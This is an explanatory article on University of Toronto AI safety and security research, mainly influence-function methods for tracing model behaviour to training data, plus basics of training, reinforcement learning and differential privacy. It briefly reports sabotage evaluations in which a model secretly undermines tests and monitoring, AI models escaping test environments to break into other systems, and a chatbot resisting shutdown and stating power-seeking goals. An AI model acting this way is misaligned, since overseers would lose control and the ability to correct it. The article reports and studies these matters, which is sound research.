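# AI Safety and Machine Learning Security Research at the University of Toronto

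## The people and groups at Toronto, and the basic concepts

The University of Toronto, a public university in Canada, has a long record in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Geoffrey Hinton's research group there produced work on speech recognition and computer vision that helped start the deep learning boom. Hinton, now an emeritus professor, has since warned that the technology could become an existential threat, as U of T News reported in *Achieving alignment*. A smaller number of Toronto researchers, spread across computer science, engineering and statistics, work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and on machine learning security, the study of attacks on such systems and defences against them. Some come from alignment research, which studies whether a system pursues what people intend, and others from security research, which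 studies what an adversary can make a system do or reveal.

Two institutes appear among almost everyone's affiliations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society is a research centre at the university where computer scientists work with lawyers, social scientists and philosophers. The Vector Institute is a separate AI research institute in Toronto, and many of the university's professors are also faculty members there.

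### Who works on what

Roger Grosse, an associate professor of computer science, works on training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. If a chatbot gives a disturbing answer, attribution should identify the training documents behind it. The mathematics grew out of his older interest in "efficient second-order approximations" for neural networks, which the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse* lists among his subjects. These approximations describe the curvature of a model's error as its internal numbers change, without requiring much computation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*, Grosse is also on the alignment team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

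David Duvenaud, an associate professor of computer science and statistics, came to Toronto in 2016 and worked mostly on probabilistic models in his first years there. His page, *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*, now gives priority to catastrophic risks from future systems, the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and evaluation, which here means testing whether a model can or would do something dangerous. He led a team that built such tests at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, according to his CV. His focus has since moved from models to societies. *David Duvenaud*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes his main question as what it will take to keep states and institutions aligned to human interests once general AI exists. This later work includes the gradual disempowerment argument, which is about people losing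 influence without any sudden takeover.

Sheila McIlraith, a professor of computer science and associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, started in knowledge representation, the part of AI that expresses facts and goals in logic so that a machine can reason with them. Her group studies how to tell an agent what to do, and what goes wrong when the instructions leave something out. In her 2023 talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, she asked how an agent can learn to act safely when its objective may be incomplete. Toryn Klassen completed his doctorate at Toronto under McIlraith and Hector Levesque and stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow. His page, *Toryn Qwyllyn Klassen*, lists side effects and the evaluation of fairness over time as his recent subjects.

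McIlraith and Klassen also run the Toronto AI Safety Reading Group, which has met since February 2021 and is open to anyone. Its schedule shows how much these groups overlap. In September 2023, Dami Choi presented joint work with Duvenaud on verifying what data a model was trained on. Two weeks later, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil presented influence functions, the tool Grosse's group uses for attribution.

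Much of the security work comes from the group led by Nicolas Papernot, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering who also has appointments in computer science and law. According to his lab's site, CleverHans, he also co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In *Nicolas Papernot*, Schmidt Sciences lists private learning, proof-of-learning, machine unlearning, model collapse and cryptographic auditing among the group's projects. The auditing work aims to make possible AI treaties under which countries could check each other's compliance.

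Papernot has also argued publicly for outside testing. In *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026), he told Adina Bresge that companies could in principle use cryptography to prove claims about their models without revealing trade secrets. But these methods are impractical at scale, so the public has to trust the companies. He would like universities to test powerful systems in contained environments and publish what they find. The proposal may be sound, though as a university professor he has an obvious stake in it.

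Zhijing Jin is an assistant professor of computer science and a research scientist at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, according to the University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin*. She studies causal reasoning in language models and how multiple AI agents interact. She did part of this work before her Toronto appointment. In her talk for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series*, she reported that models with stronger reasoning are often more prone to free-riding.

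The fairness work is older. The University of Toronto directory lists both Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel as professors of computer science. Pitassi works on complexity theory, the study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently, and Zemel works on representation learning, which concerns how a model encodes its inputs. With colleagues elsewhere, they turned the idea that similar people should be treated similarly into a mathematical condition.

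Tim Rudner, an assistant professor of statistical sciences, works on probabilistic machine learning, AI safety and AI governance, according to the University of Toronto's *Tim G. J. Rudner*. Aleksandar Nikolov, an associate professor of computer science, works on the theory of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any output can reveal about one person's data. David Lie, a professor of electrical and computer engineering and director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, is a computer security researcher known for work that led to modern trusted processors, chips that protect a program even from the machine it runs on. Lie, Nikolov and Papernot belong to the university's Security & Privacy Research Group, whose members include cryptographers and a privacy lawyer.

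Lie also leads "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems", a project that includes several of these people. Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE), the country's signals intelligence and cyber defence agency, announced 5.6 million dollars over four years for the project in July 2024, in *CSE and NSERC to fund research* (2024). Its partner NSERC is the federal funder of natural science and engineering research. The project has 18 researchers from Toronto, Concordia, Waterloo and York, though NSERC (2024) counts Lie and 18 co-applicants, so the total may be 19. Members include McIlraith, Papernot and their Toronto colleagues Nisarg Shah, Marsha Chechik and Igor Gilitschenski, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported in *SRI Director David Lie and collaborators awarded $5.6 million for cutting-edge research*.

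One of the project's goals is to train models where reliable labelled data is missing, without relying on pre-trained models from untrusted outside sources. An intelligence agency would have clear reason to fund this work. The other goals are techniques for robust, fair and interpretable models, and guidelines that help with regulation and audits. Lie describes the scope as the entire AI pipeline, from checking data for tampering to protecting privacy during training. That scope is broad for the funding, which would give each researcher less than 80,000 dollars a year if split evenly.

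### How a model learns from data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. A large language model, which often has many billions of parameters, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. To write a paragraph, a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

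Take the text "The capital of Canada is", and pretend that only three words could follow. An untrained or badly trained model might give Toronto a probability of 0.5, Montreal 0.3 and Ottawa 0.2. The training text continues with "Ottawa". The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on this example, and for language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct word:

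L = −ln p(Ottawa) = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

A model that gave Ottawa a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The gradient shows how to lower the loss. It is a list with one entry per adjustable number, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number goes up. Inside the model, each word gets a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = e^score(word) / (sum of e^score over all words)

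For this formula and loss, the gradient for each score equals the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the correct one. The gradients are 0.5 for Toronto, 0.3 for Montreal and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for Ottawa. Gradient descent moves every number a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 1, Toronto's score falls by 0.5, Montreal's falls by 0.3 and Ottawa's rises by 0.8. With these new scores, the formula gives Ottawa a probability of about 0.46, and the loss drops from 1.61 to 0.78.

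Real training does not touch the scores directly. The scores depend on the parameters, so an algorithm, backpropagation, works out the gradient for each parameter instead. If θ stands for all the parameters together and η for the step size, one step of training is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient. The computer repeats this over an enormous body of text, usually averaging the gradient over a batch of examples at each step.

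Much of the Toronto research starts from the fact that training spreads the effect of each sentence across the model. The sentence about Ottawa slightly changed a great many parameters, and other sentences then changed the same parameters again. This makes it hard to find out which documents taught the model a fact, to remove one document's effect afterwards, or to be sure that nobody can extract a private detail from the finished model.

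Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a finished model's parameters and uses the same arithmetic, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A company might take the model that now completes the sentence correctly and train it on several thousand written conversations, so that a user who asks for Canada's capital gets a polite answer instead of a plausible continuation of the question.

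### How an agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody can supply the right answer at each step but somebody can score the outcome. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. Consider a robot that has to carry coffee from an office kitchen to a desk. The process has these parts:

- A set of states: where the robot is, and whether it has the coffee.
- A set of actions: move in some direction, pick up, put down.
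- Transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The wheels might slip one time in ten, for instance.
- A reward, a number the robot receives after each step. In this case it gets 1 when the coffee reaches the desk and 0 otherwise.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and it usually counts later rewards for less by multiplying in a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay:

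r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9, the wheels never slip, and there are two routes. The direct route takes three moves and knocks over a vase. The other takes five moves and goes around it. The delivery reward arrives on the last move, so the direct route is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the detour 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The best policy therefore breaks the vase every time, because the reward depends only on delivering the coffee.

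"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next, and this assumption also applies to the reward. A reward for following an instruction such as "collect the mail first, then bring the coffee" meets the assumption only if the state records whether the robot has already collected the mail. McIlraith's group has worked extensively on tasks of this kind.

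The same framework applies to language models. The text so far is the state, the next word is the action, the model is the policy, and the reward can come from people who rate the finished answers. This is one way developers fine-tune models.

### Adversaries and accidents

Security researchers assume that somebody wants to cause harm, unlike in the vase example, where nobody wanted the vase broken. They write down a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. For the model that learned about Ottawa, one threat model has an attacker who can add pages to the training text and wants the model to answer "Toronto". Another has an attacker who can only send questions to the finished model and wants to learn whether a certain person's email was in the training data. A defence against the first attacker may do nothing against the second, so calling a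 model "secure" means little without specifying the threat model.

An adversary also changes what counts as good evidence. If the coffee robot breaks a vase on one trip in a thousand, its owner may accept that. A filter that stops 999 attacks in a thousand can be worthless, because the attacker will look for the one that works and use it every time.

Recent events do not always fit within one tradition. By October 2026 several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, says the incidents could be evidence that alignment matters, since the models behaved unpredictably, or a lapse in ordinary security practice that stronger isolation would have prevented. It calls for work on both. In the short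 term it puts containment first and says developers should by default keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet. It also calls for an international body to set standards and keep a record of containment failures. Chechik, from Lie's project, signed the letter, and the University of Toronto's *AI safety* page credits Toronto researchers with gathering hundreds of signatures for what appears to be the same letter.

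Alignment researchers have also borrowed the vocabulary of security. In *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), Joe Benton and colleagues wrote threat models in which the AI model is the attacker, secretly undermining tests of its own dangerous abilities or the monitoring of its behaviour. They tried their evaluations on Claude and concluded that minimal safeguards were enough for the models of 2024, but that stronger ones would probably be needed soon. Grosse and Duvenaud are co-authors, but the project was part of Duvenaud's time at Anthropic, so it is not strictly Toronto work.

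## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data with influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Frank Hampel introduced the method in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. This work was done elsewhere, but Roger Grosse's group at Toronto later worked out what the estimates mean for neural networks and helped make them efficient enough to compute for large language models.

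AI safety researchers hope that influence functions can help explain why a model behaves as it does. If a chatbot asks its users not to shut it down, it may be imitating stories about robots, or it may have learned to plan ahead and to treat shutdown as an obstacle. The request could be worded the same way in both cases, but different training examples should have influenced it.

### The formula

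Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

The best parameters, θ*, minimise J(θ). If one example, z, gets extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding a copy of z to the data, and setting it to −1/N has the same effect as removing one.

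The best parameters now depend on ε. Wherever they end up, the gradient there must be zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

To find out how fast they move, differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term gives H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second gives ∇L(z, θ*). Solving for the rate of change:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Researchers usually care about some measurement f, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

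−∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This number is the influence of z on f, and multiplying it by ε gives the predicted change.

A one-parameter model shows how well this works. The model fits a number θ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4, with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each data point x. The best θ is the mean, 2.5, and the Hessian is 1. If we add the point 10, the gradient of its loss at θ = 2.5 is 2.5 − 10 = −7.5, so dθ/dε is 7.5. With ε = 1/4, the formula predicts that θ will rise by 1.875. Refitting to all five points gives their mean, 4, so the true rise is only 1.5.

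The formula overshoots because it extends a straight line from ε = 0, while the true shift is 7.5ε/(1 + ε), which flattens as ε grows. With four data points the overestimate is 25%. With a thousand points averaging 2.5 it would be 0.1%. For a single document among the billions of words that a language model trains on, this error should be tiny, and other errors matter much more.

The Hessian made no difference in this example, but it is essential in a real network. Some parameters affect the loss on much of the training data, so the loss rises steeply when they move, and one more example hardly shifts them. Other parameters can change a lot without affecting the loss much, so the same gradient shifts them further. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ accounts for this difference.

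### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. It may also have no inverse. Large networks have many equally good solutions, and developers normally stop training before reaching any of them, so H can have directions with zero or negative curvature.

Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of the parameters but keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G never has negative curvature, so adding a small positive number λ, the damping term, to every entry on its diagonal guarantees that the resulting matrix has an inverse.

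The remaining problem is size. The standard method, LiSSA, avoids storing the matrix by approximating the answer step by step. But it can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new query. The largest networks analysed with influence functions had 300 million parameters before Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) turned to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

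Their solution reused an approximation that Grosse and James Martens had published in 2015 to speed up training. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, works as follows:

1. Ignore any interaction between layers. G then breaks up into separate blocks, one per layer.
2. Split the gradient of each weight in two. The weight from input i to output j has the gradient aᵢ × dⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation coming in at i and dⱼ is the gradient arriving back at output j.
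3. Each entry in the layer's block is an average of four such numbers multiplied together, aᵢ aₖ dⱼ dₗ. Replace it with the average of aᵢ aₖ times the average of dⱼ dₗ. This would be exact if activations and output gradients were independent. The whole block now follows from two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs.
4. Invert the two small matrices separately. Together, their inverses give the inverse of the whole approximate block.

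A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has 10¹² entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC stores two matrices of 10⁶ entries each, which take up eight megabytes in total.

The independence assumption in step 3 is often wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and the data consist of two examples. In the first, the activation is 1 and the output gradient is 2. In the second, both are 0. The true average of the weight's squared gradient is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation, 0.5, by the average squared output gradient, 2, and gets 1.

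In 2018 a different group, Thomas George and colleagues, published a correction called EK-FAC. It first splits each of the two small matrices into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) and the curvature along each (eigenvalues). Pairing the directions from one matrix with those from the other gives a full set of combined directions for the layer. K-FAC in effect takes the curvature along each combined direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, by averaging the squared gradient along it. In the two-example case this gives the correct answer, 2. For the layer with a million weights, EK-FAC stores another 10⁶ numbers, still far fewer than 10¹².

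EK-FAC also makes the inverse easy to apply by rotating the gradient into the new directions, dividing each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotating back. Language models add a complication because the gradient for a passage is a sum over all its words, and neighbouring words are related. Grosse and colleagues fitted the two small matrices as if the words were independent, then used the exact summed gradients to measure the curvature. For their largest model, they also had to split the small matrices into blocks to save memory, which slightly reduced accuracy. K-FADE, a later method for machine unlearning, uses the same curvature approximation.

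### Searching the training data

Once the inverse takes little compute, the remaining bottleneck is computing the training gradients. For each query, the researchers multiply the query's gradient by the inverse once, then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of every training passage they want to check. Computing gradients for the whole training set costs as much as training the model, which was already millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive search would repeat this for every query.

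Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the computation. One was TF-IDF filtering, an old method from search engines that scores documents by how many words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They computed influence only for the 10,000 best-scoring passages. But the filter will probably discard a passage that makes a similar point in different words, even if the model learned something from it.

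The other way was query batching. A training passage's gradient does not depend on the query, so the researchers could compute it once and compare it with many queries. But a single query gradient is about as big as the model, and only a handful fit in memory. They therefore compressed each one into a low-rank form, which describes a big matrix with a few columns and rows. Keeping 32 of each lost almost nothing and let them fit hundreds of queries in memory at once. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about five million random passages would find as many highly influential ones as the filter did, and they scanned at least ten million.

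### What the 2023 study found

Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, the three lead authors, all had Toronto affiliations, but this was an Anthropic project. The team studied four of Anthropic's research models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The queries ranged from simple facts to maths problems, code and strange replies from an Anthropic chatbot. For each query, they looked for the training passages of 512 tokens (words or word fragments) that most raised the probability of the reply.

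In one exchange, a user tells the chatbot that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The chatbot refuses and says that it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little else in common with it. One was about the Anglican church in colonial America, and another was about a coalition government in Israel that had no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and wants its crew to stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert and did not involve AI.

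Other queries showed the same shift from shared words to shared themes. For a word problem about a girl named Natalia selling clips to her friends, an influential passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator, while one for the largest model was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls. The language of a passage also mattered less in larger models. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

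These examples are probably tidier than the raw results. For a few queries, the paper shows the second, third or fourth most influential passage because it was more interesting. The team also screened out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, since these tended to look irrelevant, and could not tell whether that influence was real or an error. As a partial check, crowdworkers read the top passages for seven queries and judged most of them relevant.

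#### Many small contributions

A few passages had far more influence than the rest. The scores of the top 500 passages, out of five million, roughly followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query.

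Yet even the top passages had little influence on their own. On the team's scale, an influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and scores rarely exceeded 0.1, an increase of about 10%. This suggests that the replies drew on many passages rather than copying one or two. To check that the method could detect copying, the team also tried six famous quotations, including the Gettysburg Address. Each time, the top passages contained the quotation.

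#### Layers and word order

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, the influence of a passage can be split into a contribution from each layer. On average, the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model contributed about equally. For simple facts and memorised quotations, most of the influence was in the upper layers, close to the output. For maths, code and translation, it was in the middle layers. When the team counted only the middle layers for a query about how economists measure inflation, the top passage discussed several economic indicators but never mentioned the Consumer Price Index, which was the correct answer. Many earlier studies had saved computation by looking only at the last layer, and these results suggest that they missed much of the influence.

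Influence also depended heavily on word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages almost always mentioned the office before the name. To check that this wasn't a coincidence, the researchers wrote sentences about Zorald Pfaff, first president of the invented Republic of Astrobia. Sentences with the office first had high influence on a query in the same order. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the office didn't change it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, and the statement about who held the office added nothing. In a translation example, swapping the order of the English and Mandarin text cut the influence from 0.116 to 0.030, and the Mandarin text by itself scored 0.020.

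The proposed explanation is that a network's lower layers handle words it has already read and its upper layers handle words it is about to predict. Learning about George Washington when his name is read would then not update what the model stores for predicting his name, or vice versa. This is plausible, but the experiment measured influence scores and did not train a model on the new sentences. Influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so a model trained on those sentences might still learn to reverse facts.

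#### Role-playing

The team examined two more replies in which the chatbot sounded like a dangerous AI. In one it described a plan to make paperclips until resources ran out, and in the other it stated goals of acquiring power and defending itself against humans. For the largest model, the most influential training passages for both replies were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. In the shutdown case they were mostly science fiction. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating types of characters in its training data at a fairly abstract level, since they found no near-identical sentences there.

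They also found no influential passages about complex plans, which they took as weak evidence that the chatbot was not planning. The evidence is weak because a model that had learned to plan would probably have learned it from a huge number of examples, so no single one would stand out. Imitation is still the simpler explanation for these replies, but it may not be for those of much more capable models.

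The study had other limits that affect how far its results reach:

- It covered only pretrained models, before any fine-tuning into a chatbot. The results therefore concern how a reply became possible, and not why the finished chatbot chose it. The model that had actually written the replies was also larger than any of the four.
- It counted only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. It left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.
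- It searched only a fraction of the training data, so it probably missed some passages with even more influence.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

The natural way to check an influence estimate is to delete the example, train the model again and see what happens. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported that influence functions often fail this test in neural networks, and called them fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found the same mismatch and split it into five parts:

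- The warm-start gap: retraining from scratch can reach a different solution, while an influence function looks only at the area around the existing one.
- The proximity gap: the damping term penalises moving far from the current parameters, and real retraining has no such penalty.
- The non-convergence gap: if the original training stopped early, training for longer changes the model whether or not anyone deletes an example.
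- The linearisation error: this comes from using a straight-line approximation, as in the prediction of 1.875 when the true shift was 1.5.
- The solver error: the computer finds only an approximate answer when it applies the inverse.

For each network, the researchers deleted one random training example and retrained, repeating this 20 times. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in every neural network they tried, from image classifiers to a small language model. In most of these networks, the last two parts were at least ten times smaller. The first three parts arise because retraining and influence functions measure different things, so they are not really errors.

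To pin down the question that influence functions do answer, the researchers defined the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters that minimise

(1/N) × Σ D(new output on xᵢ, old output on xᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the parameters at the end of the original training. The first term uses D, the Bregman divergence, to penalise changes in the model's outputs on the training data. For the squared loss above, D is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The second term changes the weight of the example in question, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were.

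In the earlier example, suppose that training on 1, 2, 3, 4 stopped too soon, at θ = 2. Adding 10 and training to the end raises θ by 2, to 4, but 0.5 of that rise would have happened without the new point, because the fit had not yet reached 2.5. The PBRF treats 2 as the right answer for the old data and measures how far the new point pulls θ away from it. Without damping, θ rises by 1.6, to 3.6.

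Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with three versions of the true change in test loss, on images of handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the existing solution | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
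| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates' match with the PBRF is weaker when only the ranking of examples is compared. For LeNet, for example, the rank correlation was 0.52. But the estimates clearly track the PBRF rather than the results of retraining.

Whether this makes influence functions useful depends on what people want from them. Bae and colleagues found that the PBRF works for finding mislabelled data, which only requires knowing which examples affect the model in unusual ways. But a company might want to know whether its chatbot would still resist shutdown if certain stories had been removed before training. A good match with the PBRF is not enough to answer this, because the answer depends on how the model would behave if it were retrained without those stories.

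The same doubt applies to the 2023 study, which checked its estimates only against the PBRF. On that test, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster, and both were more accurate than a dot product of gradients that ignores curvature. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined how well the PBRF captures the training effects they ultimately cared about.

### SOURCE: following the training run

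Later work from the group returned to predicting retraining, with a better test. Removing one example from a large dataset changes so little that random differences between training runs can drown out the effect. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, therefore relied mainly on the linear datamodeling score, which Sung Min Park and colleagues had introduced in 2023. It works like this:

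1. Pick a random half of the training data and add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The total is the method's prediction for that half.
2. Train the model on that half several times with different random seeds, and average the results.
3. Repeat for 100 random halves, and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results.

Their own method, SOURCE, follows an example's effect through the rest of training. Training on an example z nudges the model's parameters slightly. Along a direction with curvature σ, each later step with step size η multiplies the remaining nudge by about 1 − ησ. After K steps, a share of roughly e^(−ηKσ) remains, so the nudge fades faster in directions with higher curvature. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, about 0.005% of the nudge remains where the curvature is 1, compared with 99% where it is 0.001.

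Tracing a training example's effect exactly through a training run requires storing the parameters at every step, and the largest model for which the researchers knew this had been done had 300,000 parameters. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Most of the experiments used six saved copies of the model and three segments, and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. With only one segment, SOURCE is almost the same as an ordinary influence function with the damping λ set to 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of training steps. This gives a reason for the damping term, which people had mostly chosen by hand.

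SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions and other methods on all the tasks, except when the researchers averaged scores over several training runs on CIFAR-10, an image task. Its advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. Such tests included models trained for only three passes over partly mislabelled data, and models trained on one dataset and then another, with the aim of tracing behaviour back to the first.

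The second case resembles the training of a chatbot, which goes through pretraining and then fine-tuning, so SOURCE could in principle address one of the main limits of the 2023 study. But it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function if it uses six saved copies of the model, and more copies take proportionally more. The largest model in the tests was a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about 120 million parameters. The largest model in the 2023 study was more than 400 times larger.

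### ASTRA: a more accurate inverse

SOURCE changed what was being estimated, but the group also found that the old formula had been underperforming because it was computed inaccurately. EK-FAC gives a quick answer that more computing time doesn't improve, while LiSSA's answer improves with time, but very slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined the two in an algorithm called ASTRA. McIlraith, who leads Toronto's work on specifying tasks for agents, is a co-author.

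The task is to find a vector x that satisfies (G + λI)x = ∇f. ASTRA takes EK-FAC's estimate of x as its first guess. It then measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equation, uses EK-FAC again to turn the difference into a correction, and repeats.

Suppose, as an example with single numbers, that the equation is 4x = 8 and the approximate method uses 5 instead of 4. The first guess is 8/5 = 1.6. Since 4 × 1.6 = 6.4, the shortfall is 1.6, and dividing it by 5 gives a correction of 0.32. The next guesses are 1.92 and 1.984. They approach the correct answer, 2, because each shortfall is calculated with the correct number, 4, even though it is then divided by 5. In practice ASTRA takes smaller steps because it estimates G from random batches of data. It usually settled in fewer than 200 steps, whereas LiSSA can take thousands.

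The more accurate inverse led to better predictions in almost every setting. With ASTRA, influence functions reached a rank correlation of around 0.5 with retraining in many settings, and averaging over models with different random seeds often raised this to about 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network for images, where the correlation rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with an averaged version of ASTRA. Averaging may account for part of that gain, but there is good reason to expect ASTRA to help here because EK-FAC needs extra assumptions to handle convolutional layers.

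Wang and colleagues traced much of the benefit to directions with low curvature. LiSSA converges quickly in high-curvature directions but very slowly in low-curvature ones, so stopping it early in effect adds extra damping. When the researchers deliberately removed the low-curvature directions, the predictions became much worse. Some earlier poor results for influence functions may therefore be due to inaccurate solutions of the equations rather than a flaw in the idea.

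A rank correlation of 0.5 is still modest. Squaring it suggests that the estimates explain only about a quarter of the variation in how the retrained models rank. That is useful for picking out passages to examine more closely, but it is weak evidence that a particular document caused a particular behaviour. The largest model tested was again GPT-2, and even at that size the researchers had to fine-tune 1,000 models to get the true answers. Doing the same for a model with tens of billions of parameters would be impractical.

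### Rival methods and recent work

Some alternatives to influence functions, such as TracIn, avoid the Hessian. TracIn saves copies of the model during training. For each copy, it takes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient and scales it by the step size, then adds up the results. This is simple, but it only approximates the training path between the saved copies. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, TracIn performed better than influence functions on models that had barely trained, and worse on models that were close to finished.

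Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, rely on retraining instead. The method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples each subset contained. This takes a great deal of computation. TRAK, from Park and colleagues, gets similar quality with much less computation by treating the trained network as a linear model and randomly compressing its gradients into far fewer dimensions. Wang and colleagues suspect that some methods of compressing gradients lose the low-curvature directions that ASTRA's results depend on. ASTRA beat both TRAK and TracIn in most of the tests that its own developers set up.

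Another kind of tool searches for copied text. OLMoTrace (2025) finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in the training data, which can run to trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works well for memorised facts but cannot show how a model combined several sources into a translation or a piece of reasoning. A match also does not prove that the passage affected the output, and the search misses influential passages that share no phrases with it. For a suspicious reply, it would make sense to run the text search first, because it takes little compute and its results are easy to verify.

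In 2025 Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended attribution to estimate how the data affect the range of outputs that different training runs could produce, which accounts for the randomness of training better than a single score does. In 2026 Matthew Kowal and colleagues introduced Concept Influence, which traces the concepts a model represents internally, rather than a single reply, to the training data. This could suit safety work better, since developers are likely to care more about the source of a tendency to deceive than about the source of one deceptive sentence.

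Barez and colleagues consider influence functions increasingly practical for language models with billions of parameters, partly because of EK-FAC and ASTRA. They still list memory and computing requirements as obstacles at the scale of the most advanced models, along with approximation errors that build up over training. One use they suggest is finding the data behind a dangerous ability and filtering it out before training the next model, but they think it is still unclear whether influence functions can identify that data reliably enough.

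## Training models with differential privacy, from teacher ensembles to language models

Influence functions estimate how much one training example affected a model. Privacy researchers want to keep that effect small for every example, because a model that depends heavily on one example can reveal it. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including personal details.

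Membership inference is a leak that is harder to see, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Attackers usually look at the model's confidence, since models tend to give the right answer a higher probability on examples they were trained on. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that your record was in the data also learns your diagnosis.

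Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any such attack can achieve. It has to be part of training, whereas machine unlearning tries to remove personal data from a model already trained on it.

### What the guarantee means for one person

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

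Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

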